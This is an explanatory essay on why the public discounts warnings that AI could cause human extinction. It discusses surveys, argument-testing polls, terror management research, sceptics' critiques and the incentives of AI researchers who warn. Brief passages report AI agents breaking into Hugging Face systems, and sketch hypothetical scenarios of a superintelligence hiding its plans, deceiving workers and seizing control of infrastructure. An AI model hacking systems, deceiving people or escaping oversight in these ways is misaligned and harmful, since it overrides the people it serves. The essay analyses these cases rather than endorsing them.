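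People who doubt rapid growth aren't always making a mistake. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) took the data that METR had used as evidence of exponential growth and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. In their fit, growth had already started to slow. They were arguing that the exponential forecasts are fragile, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. But a listener who asks whether the doubling will continue may already understand exponential growth, and explaining the arithmetic again won't answer her question.

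### Psychological distance

Menon and Zhang drew on a theory about *psychological distance*, which is how far removed an event feels from a person's own life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists time, space, social connection and likelihood as four sources of this distance. People tend to think about an event more concretely the closer it feels. On this theory, moving the date of job loss from 2060 to 2026 should make it easier to picture and therefore more worrying.

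A date, however, changes only how far away the event seems in time. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found in surveys from the United States and Germany that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. People who expect the damage to fall on others can accept an early date calmly. A date that seems too early may even make the event feel more remote, because the event then seems less likely. If the credibility explanation for the 2060 result is right, this is probably what happened there.

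Showing people the threat to their own work may create more urgency than giving them a near date. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Climate campaigners have also long struggled with a danger that seems far off, and attempts to make it feel closer have had mixed results. *OceanChat* (2025) tested conversations with AI characters about the sea. The characters held people's attention, but their stories were not enough to reduce psychological distance or shift policy preferences. Because the stories didn't make climate change feel closer, the study can't show what would have happened if they had.

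*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test on 1,654 people. Those who felt more empathy with people in the future supported climate policy more strongly, as did those who felt more fear. But the experimenters could randomise only which messages people read, so readers who already favoured climate policy may have found the messages more moving.

Ashkinaze and colleagues made risks feel closer, so they could examine what followed. Their participants wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In the science funding study, for instance, each participant's story involved a 14-month wait for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

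| Topic | Participants | Closeness, against expert's story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, against expert's story | Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Cyberattacks on satellites | 894 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The two risks came closer by almost the same amount, but policy attitudes changed several times as much for satellites as for science funding. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced the first study's two attitude questions with seven more sensitive ones in the second. They had also expected a larger effect for satellites, a less polarising subject. In the science study, attitudes changed among people who knew little about science funding and hardly at all among the rest.

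Perhaps a near date changes people's views mainly on policies they don't yet have an opinion about. That would help explain the result on basic income, since many Americans had probably made up their minds about it before anyone connected it with AI. Limits on advanced AI are less familiar, so a campaign for them might have more room to persuade.

### Whether people have a date in mind at all

A rival explanation is that most people have no firm date in mind for transformative AI, so a near one neither surprises nor alarms them. There is some evidence that people's ideas about AI are vague. Only 24% of Battiston and colleagues' control group knew that language models work by prediction. When asked in an open question how AI and automation would affect the labour market, about 30% said "don't know" or gave an unclassifiable answer.

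But uncertainty about the date should, by itself, make people revise their estimates more when they hear a forecast. Suppose a listener's best guess is 2040, with a standard deviation of 20 years, and she hears a forecast of 2030, to which she assigns a standard deviation of 10 years. The usual rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the forecast gets 80% of the weight and her new guess is 2032. If the standard deviation of her original guess were 5 years, the same forecast would get only 20% of the weight and her new guess would be 2038.

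Menon and Zhang's respondents behaved more like the second listener, and the researchers describe the respondents' beliefs as stubborn. But distrust of the forecast would produce the same result. If the first listener thinks the forecast could easily be off by 40 years, she also moves only to 2038, even if her own guess was vague. The respondents' ratings of their own confidence can help separate the two explanations. If firm beliefs were the obstacle, unconfident people should have moved further than confident ones.

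Many respondents may also have already expected AI about that soon. When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, many expected advanced AI by about 2028. That could explain the weak response to 2026 and 2030, but not why the 2060 group became more worried, since anyone who expected AI by 2028 should have found 2060 reassuring. So this explanation works only in a weaker form, in which people are unsure of their own dates, distrust new ones, and don't connect either with anything they need to do.

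A listener who fully accepts a near date still has to judge what will happen then. Karger and Kuusela (2026), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

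## Why the catastrophe claim is discounted

Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years can still doubt that it would kill anyone, but outright disbelief is only one reason people give for dismissing the danger. When Rethink Priorities asked doubters for their reasons in 2023, about half said that AI was not a threat yet or that other problems mattered more. Either answer is compatible with thinking that AI could eventually cause a catastrophe.

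### What doubters say

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey of 1,101 Americans, who read the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 extinction statement and explained in their own words why they agreed or disagreed. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could count under several.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people | Example, in paraphrase |
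|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | Climate change will finish us long before AI could |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | Governments using AI on their own people are the bigger danger |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | 74 | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | 30 | AI does only what people program it to do |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 | We should embrace the technology |
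| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 17 | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | Worried people watch too many films |

The wording of the statement partly explains the top answer. It leads people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many objected to that comparison ("It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote). They might still have wanted the government to regulate AI. Younger doubters mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43.3% to 27.8%), frequently climate change.

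The 80 people who simply denied that AI would cause extinction made up about 7% of the full sample. This figure understates disbelief, because some doubters will have given another reason or agreed with the statement anyway. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% of respondents put the probability of extinction from AI at zero, and around 30% put it at 4% or less.

The "not yet" comments are odder, because many respondents saw no need to worry about extinction in 2023 simply because AI could not cause it then. That follows only if AI won't become capable of it soon, or if people would have time to respond once it did, and few respondents argued for either. Rethink Priorities suggested that advocates explain why preparation has to start early, which they can do without defending a near date.

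Some of these comments seem less plausible now. One respondent thought AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later everyone was still here. More capable systems don't rebut that objection, because it is about the track record of people who give warnings.

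Rethink Priorities also cautioned that the stated reasons may be rationalisations. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and when asked, they give a reason that sounds sensible. They may also have several reasons, so rebutting one changes nothing. A campaigner could explain that AI can act in ways nobody programmed and leave the listener just as doubtful. To learn which arguments matter, someone has to present them and see whether people's estimates change.

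### Testing arguments one at a time

The research group AI Impacts ran what it calls a "small and scrappy" poll to test whether arguments change people's estimates of AI risk. Its report, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four rounds with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

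The researchers used ten real arguments and a control. They introduced the control like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main round, 65% of participants kept their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small relative to the average estimate of 24%. If roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

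AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments. Three did best at raising estimates:

- People with much more power might choose outcomes that most others would consider catastrophic.
- AI could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands.
- Events could start to move too fast for humans to control.

The top three arguments all describe ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about new and hostile agents ranked next, such as the comparison of AI to a second species that would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. More abstract points did worse, such as the claims that nobody understands the inner workings of AI systems or that large changes bring large risks. The appeal to expert opinion ranked last.

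The human arguments probably did better because everyone has seen people misuse power, so a listener can accept the danger without first accepting that software could have goals of its own. The result matches Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. But if the researchers divided the main sample evenly, only about 45 people read each argument. With groups that small, the balance of people moving up or down could be off by 17 points for any single argument, so the exact order is unreliable.

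The failure of the expert-opinion argument is probably weaker evidence of distrust in experts than it seems. Participants read that the median expert in several relevant groups put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at roughly 0.4% to 5%, while the participants' median was 11%. As a reader of the results pointed out, anyone who believed the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. Citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% might have had the opposite effect.

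The music argument is more awkward for anyone who hopes to persuade by reasoning. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. They may have been judging whether AI would contribute to music, and it is a good argument for that. All eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 on average, so the high ranking may not mean much.

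The clearest result came from the small first round, in which the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. In public debate, someone nearly always supplies the counterarguments, so an advocate who tests a message without them will overestimate its effect. It would be more useful to test the message with each objection followed by a reply.

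### How would software kill anyone?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. When CNN asked him to describe a scenario that could lead to extinction, he pointed to the hacking by OpenAI's agents. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had.

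People can picture how a bomb or a virus kills, but a computer program has no obvious way to do it, which makes the catastrophe claim harder to believe. Only two of the doubters in Rethink Priorities' research mentioned AI's lack of a body, and another asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. But the same difficulty may explain many of the 80 comments that simply denied AI would cause extinction.

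One answer is that nobody can know the method in advance. *The problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the extinction argument, says that predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do seems impossible today, but argues that most goals such a system could have would be very bad for people. Someone who plays chess against a far better player can likewise expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat her. The comparison has limits, because a chess player knows that her opponent wants to win and has the pieces to do it, whereas a doubter may not accept that an AI would have a goal that threatens people or the means to achieve it.

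A second answer gives a motive and a rough cause of death. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known argument that AI would cause human extinction. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they argue that the AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described human deaths as a side effect of this. The AI wouldn't need to hate anyone, just as a construction company can destroy an anthill without hating ants. This answer doesn't explain how the AI would get control of the resources, which is what doubters ask about.

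Some advocates deliberately say less than they could. In *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a discussion thread for newcomers, one participant mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion of nanobots (microscopic robots) and says he can think of other methods but considers them too dangerous to share. Withholding them may be responsible, but a sceptical newcomer can't tell whether he has an answer at all. Another participant replies that nanobots are a terrible method because nobody has invented them.

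*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. Critch and Tsimerman hoped that presenting these possibilities openly would help build public support for prevention.

#### The mom test

Advocates discussing which story to tell sometimes propose a "mom test", which a story passes if it would convince your mother in a few minutes, assuming she has no technical background. Two invented scenarios show what kind of story passes.

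In one catastrophe scenario, a superintelligent system secretly designs a technology that no human has thought of, pays people to make the parts without telling them what the parts are for, and uses the finished product to kill everyone before anyone can react. This sounds like magic at first, and few listeners will stay for the explanation that makes it more reasonable. People regularly invent things that earlier generations could not have imagined, factories make parts for strangers every day, and a system that expected resistance would have reason to hide its plans.

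In the other scenario, companies let AI run their purchasing, production and hiring because their competitors do. Armies let it direct their drones because the enemy's drones react faster. Each decision saves money or prevents a defeat, and after some years nobody remembers how to manage without the systems. Automated industry uses more and more of the land, water and electricity. When governments finally try to take back control, they find that the same systems run their communications, supplies and weapons.

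The second story passes the test more easily because greed and the fear of falling behind drive it, and both are familiar. It is weaker near the end, where a listener may accept that society could become dangerously dependent on AI but assume that governments would step in well before people started dying. The advocate then has to explain why they might not, perhaps by pointing to lobbying or to earlier problems that governments acted on too late.

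A catastrophe story doesn't even need superhuman AI. *Slopworld 2035* describes a future in which AI *dumber* than people disempowers and destroys humanity because of hype, greed and overconfidence. Such AI is easy to believe in, but a listener who accepts the story has no particular reason to fear superintelligence.

Advocates disagree about whether to mention engineered diseases. Some avoid them because the listener then has to believe in two unfamiliar dangers at once. Others think biological weapons are too important to leave out, and say that officials take them seriously. The AI Impacts test is slight evidence for including them, since the argument about dangerous technologies was among the top three.

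#### Plausible stories and probable ones

Even a believable scenario has a low probability. Marcus says in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the future is vastly more likely to depart from the story in *AI 2027* than to follow it. He is right, and the same is true of any detailed forecast. But the catastrophe claim covers every route to disaster. If a listener thinks there are ten mutually exclusive routes and gives each a 1% chance, she can correctly dismiss any one of them as unlikely, but she should put the total chance of catastrophe at 10%.

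If advocates give no scenario, people ask how a catastrophe would happen, and if they give one, people judge the whole claim by that story. Offering two or three short, different scenarios might reduce the problem, but AI Impacts gave each participant only one argument, so its test can't show whether this works.

A better account of how AI would kill people will not persuade everyone either. BlueDot Impact's *Why might misaligned advanced AI cause catastrophe* notes that sceptics often doubt people would build and deploy dangerous systems in the first place. Others expect people to develop strong defences once they see signs of danger.

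### The part played by films

Advocates have long worried about sounding like science fiction. In 2023 the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill literally everyone (Krueger, 2023, *Facing ai extinction*). By September 2026 the subject was respectable enough in Washington for Senator Bernie Sanders to propose a ban on superintelligence and convene a briefing for senators, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

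Few people seem to dismiss the claim openly as science fiction. Only about ten of the 342 doubters mentioned it, and they did so in 2023, when officials could still laugh at the question. Films may have a larger, unspoken effect by shaping what people imagine when they hear the claim. Machines in films tend to have bodies and want revenge or power. Someone picturing this will naturally object that real AI has no emotions or no physical form, and both objections appear in the comments. Neither addresses Soares's argument, in which people die because the AI is indifferent to them.

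The idea that these objections come from films is a guess, and people could easily arrive at them without films. An experimenter could test the guess by describing the same risk to everyone, comparing the risk to a well-known film for a random half, and counting how many in each group object that AI has no feelings.

Films also make the claim easier to imagine. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator*, did so to explain his worry about AI, not to mock the idea. For someone like him, the film shows how AI could cause a catastrophe, which advocates struggle to describe, although the film's version is probably wrong.

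### Reminders of death

People may reject the claim because the thought of everyone dying is too frightening. This idea usually rests on *terror management theory*, which holds that people know they will die, could not function if they dwelt on it, and so have psychological defences against the thought. One supposed defence is to hold more tightly to the values of one's own culture. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American participants think about their own deaths. These participants preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did.

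If the theory is right, a warning about extinction might backfire. People would push the thought away, then defend what they already believed, which might include faith in technological progress.

A large replication failed to find the basic effect, that thinking about death makes people defend their country more. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that 21 American laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. Half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from researchers behind the original work, and the other half designed their own from the published description. Neither group found the effect. The timing may have mattered, because the laboratories collected the data around Donald Trump's election in 2016, and at least one of the original researchers would not have run the study then.

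*A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalyzes the data under many different assumptions. Most of the analyses gave evidence that the effect is absent, which is a stronger result than failing to detect it.

The older studies are numerous but unreliable. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) discusses a review of more than 800 of them and finds clear signs that researchers selectively reported the results that supported the theory. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pools 64 results on the related prediction that people reminded of death conform more to whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but correcting for selective reporting lowered it to between −0.36 and 0.15, depending on the method.

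One part of the theory has been replicated. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries asked people to write about either their own death or dental pain, then complete word puzzles such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the puzzles straight away.

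That timing is a problem for using the theory to explain why people dismiss extinction. In the standard account, people suppress thoughts of death immediately after a reminder, and the thoughts return a few minutes later. Rife and colleagues found the reverse, though they did not measure whether the reminders changed attitudes.

*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five failed attempts to reproduce the effect of thinking about death on attitudes. The first study is the closest test to an AI warning, because 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Their later judgements of an anti-American essay, and of how much bail to set for a prostitute, did not differ detectably from those of 41 people who had written about dental pain. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a smaller effect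 could have been missed.

Some people may still avoid the subject. Plenty of people turn off upsetting news, and one of Rethink Priorities' respondents disliked what they called the "fearful/pessimistic approach". But most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll said they were concerned about human survival, which one would not expect from a public in denial. Advocates have very little evidence for claiming that doubters are simply afraid of death.

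### The sceptics' explanation

Sceptics say people discount the claim simply because the evidence for it is weak. The fullest version of this argument is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. They looked for evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found mostly parables. They complain that the chapter on why AI would develop alien motives contains a long dialogue between fictional creatures and a story about an invented company, but almost no research on real systems.

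Barnett and colleagues' main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that no observation seems to count against it. They note that millions of people use AI every day, and it rarely if ever plots to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendliness reveals little about what the systems would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

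The disagreement is about how likely AI would be to behave well now if it were going to be dangerous later. A listener might start with a 10% estimate that AI will become dangerous, and think that safe AI would have a 99% chance of behaving well today. If she thinks AI that will become dangerous would have a 90% chance of behaving just as well today, seeing good behaviour lowers her estimate only to about 9%. If she puts that chance at 30%, her estimate falls to about 3%. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a figure close to 90% and Barnett and colleagues one closer to 30%, and ordinary experience with chatbots can't show who is right.

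That experience probably affects people anyway. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that people had started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. Six months later, Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views and revived the subject.

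Barnett and colleagues also expect engineers to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing new versions and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this fails for superintelligence because the first serious mistake would kill everyone. The sceptics reply that AI will pass through a long middle period in which it can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, so people will have time to learn.

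The break-in at Hugging Face looks like an example from that middle period, and both sides can use it as evidence. The agents did real damage, but people stopped them and OpenAI could learn from it. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the system a route to the internet. On her account this was poor security, which a company can fix. But the plan to observe and correct problems depends on noticing them, and neither company knew at first what was happening.

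Advocates make two further replies in the comments on the essay. The first is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it earlier, critics dismiss the demonstration as artificial. The second is that even a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness, rather than alien motives, could be disastrous.

Right or wrong, the sceptics' argument explains little of the public's doubt about AI. Hardly any of the quoted commenters complain about a lack of evidence. They mention climate change, Siri, or the belief that programs only follow instructions, which informed sceptics would also reject. If people were carefully weighing the evidence, the gap between the real arguments and the one about music would probably also be larger.

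The objection is stronger against the numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Ball thinks the figure has no basis. Axios explains that people inside a lab can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety warning, since nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Unlike the risk of a plane crash, however, the risk of human extinction can't be estimated by counting past cases.

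A listener who doubts Hubinger's estimate still needs one of her own. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he is about right, and otherwise puts the risk at 1%, her overall estimate is 2.8%, far more than anyone would accept on a flight. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that he is about right, and otherwise puts the risk at one in a million, her overall estimate is about 0.01%. Almost all of the difference comes from how much she trusts the person giving the warning.

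## Who gives the warning and what they stand to gain

Most people can't check for themselves whether AI might kill everyone, so they mostly judge the person who tells them. They can ask whether the speaker knows the subject, is sincere, and gains anything from being believed. This is hard with AI because the people with the best access to the most advanced systems mostly work for the companies that build them. Many also own shares in those companies, and the shares are worth more if people expect AI to become very powerful. Outside academics have less to gain, but they often see a system only after its release.

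How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a listener starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe. She thinks an independent researcher would have a 60% chance of speaking out if the danger were real and a 10% chance if it weren't. The researcher's warning should raise her estimate to 24%. She gives a company head an 80% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, because alarming talk is good for business. The company head's warning should raise her estimate only to about 7%. His motive makes the warning very weak evidence, but it gives her no reason to go below 5% or to conclude that the danger is invented.

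### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* (Indulgexpress) quotes his claim that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports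 that he thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.

Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want) and was not clearly on track to find one. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, also warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

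On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's first commitment. President Trump had said the day before that he had no concerns about extinction, and he later called the fears a hoax.

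The press took up the story at once. The *Guardian* asked how seriously people should take the warnings and quoted both supporters and sceptics, and Vox announced in a headline that "the AI freakout" had gone mainstream. Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues had looked at rural property as part of their contingency plans. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October, Philip Ball complains that most journalists were far too trusting, hardly examining where the claims came from and assuming that the people making the technology must know best.

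### Danger as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI. In Serazio (2026), *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, an essay for *Fortune*, he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation.

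Ball complains more broadly that the AI industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He argues that it has encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that their warnings support the myth by implying that AI is dangerous because its makers are so clever.

Serazio says the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it, and Ball thinks the industry now believes its own myth. Neither claim requires anyone to be lying. Coxon's assurance that this was no marketing stunt therefore doesn't rebut them, since an honest warning can also raise a company's share price.

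Whether a warning raises an AI company's value depends on how the audience interprets it. Investors may hear that AI is powerful and ignore the danger. Customers have less reason to welcome the warning, and legislators may respond with restrictions that hurt the company. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, for example, would carry penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work.

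Hubinger also admitted in his reply that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. A marketing department might boast that a product is dangerously powerful, but few would approve a statement that nobody knows how to control it. Serazio's argument therefore works better for vague talk of immense power than for a specific admission like this one.

Defenders of the warnings reply that the concern is older than the companies' products. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that people were theorising about superintelligent AI long before 2017, when Google researchers published the paper that led to today's systems. Nobody can have invented the idea to sell chatbots that didn't yet exist, but a company can still use an old idea for a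 new purpose. The reply is therefore a good defence of Bostrom but a weaker one of a chief executive who repeats the warning shortly before a share sale.

Listeners should apply the same test to people who deny the danger. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to call the fears exaggerated. The founders of Mechanize, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, have a stake in the industry too. Mechanize also sponsored Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which carries an advertisement for Mechanize engineering jobs with salaries of $300,000 to $400,000. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong, and neither does Anthropic's share sale make Hubinger wrong.

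### Which warnings cost something

A *costly signal* is an action that would require a sacrifice from someone who didn't mean it. Talking usually requires little sacrifice, so listeners learn more about a speaker's sincerity from what he gives up. The people who gave the September warnings varied widely in how much they gave up.

| Who | Action | Visible cost | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
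| Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic | His job, and shares due two months later | He still owns shares in OpenAI |
| Hubinger | Gave his estimate and admitted there was no plan | Possible trouble with colleagues or investors | He kept his job |
| Christiano | Warned of loss of control | Little | He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, whose work matters more if the danger is real |
| Amodei | Asked the industry to slow down | Little, unless Anthropic slows down alone | A joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from competition |

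Coxon made the clearest sacrifice. He left Anthropic after only four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Other researchers have left AI companies over safety, but Mills points out that they did so after years of work, presumably owning their shares by then. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, which is some evidence of sincerity, though he also gave his age as a reason.

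Coxon's OpenAI shares weaken his case a little, because he still benefits if warnings raise the value of the whole industry. But giving warnings would be an odd way to make money, since he could have stayed two more months and owned Anthropic shares as well.

His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be false. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that pressure would force it to cut corners later. So listeners should not assume that he left because of a secret disaster.

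Employees who aren't ready to resign can sign an open letter. Signing is less risky than resigning because an employer can't easily punish everyone who signs, and a long list of names shows that the worry isn't confined to one unhappy researcher. But colleagues read the same internal reports and talk to each other, so a hundred signatures from one company are much weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching the same conclusion separately.

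A company can make its warning most convincing by giving up revenue. Singal reports that OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Politico* also reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of questions about safety. If that report is accurate, it weakens Serazio's argument that the alarm was supposed to help with that sale. But a company can have several reasons for a delay and name the most flattering one.

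### Why they keep building it

Many listeners object more simply that people who really thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it. Coxon raised this objection himself. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he says many people at OpenAI have never deeply absorbed the risk. He says people at Anthropic understand it well but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they had better get there first.

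Stanciuc calls the companies' situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because a company that stopped alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. The companies' own answer is roughly the same.

An AI company's leaders can build superintelligence and ask every company to stop without contradicting themselves. Suppose Anthropic's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careless one does. If Anthropic stays out of the race, the risk is 20%. If joining gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk falls to about 17%. If every company stopped, the risk might be close to zero for now. Someone with these beliefs should keep building while asking everyone, including himself, to stop, and Amodei's essay fits that pattern.

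But the answer depends on several things that outsiders can't easily check. The company must actually be more careful than its rivals, which any of them can claim to be. Its rivals must be likely to go ahead without it. Most importantly, its participation must not speed up the race much. If one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and that adds four percentage points to the risk whoever wins, joining raises the total risk from 20% to about 21%.

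Coxon thinks the companies are too sure of this reasoning. He calls accepting the race an arrogant gamble, and told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helps people justify pushing ahead. It is also very convenient for people whose salaries depend on staying in the race to believe that they have to. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic has said it is taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Listeners will find that easier to believe when they can see what the company has given up to do it.

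Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, offers another reason people might fear a disaster and carry on. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she suggests that executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are. She compares them to bankers before the 2008 crash, who gambled mostly with other people's money. On this view, the executives may be sincere about the danger and still be the wrong people to decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

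### Where the estimates come from

A listener who believes Hubinger is sincere still has to ask how he could know. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that he couldn't, at least not as a number. In September 2026 they republished a 2024 essay with a new introduction as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). They object that people assume a percentage comes from a tested method, when in this case there isn't one, but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

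They consider three ways to arrive at a probability:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI companies, governments and machines that don't exist yet.
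- **Personal judgement.** This is all that remains, and the result may be no more than a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor think guesses are a poor basis for laws. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to give the people who lose out a reason they could accept, and an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% is a weak reason. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel.

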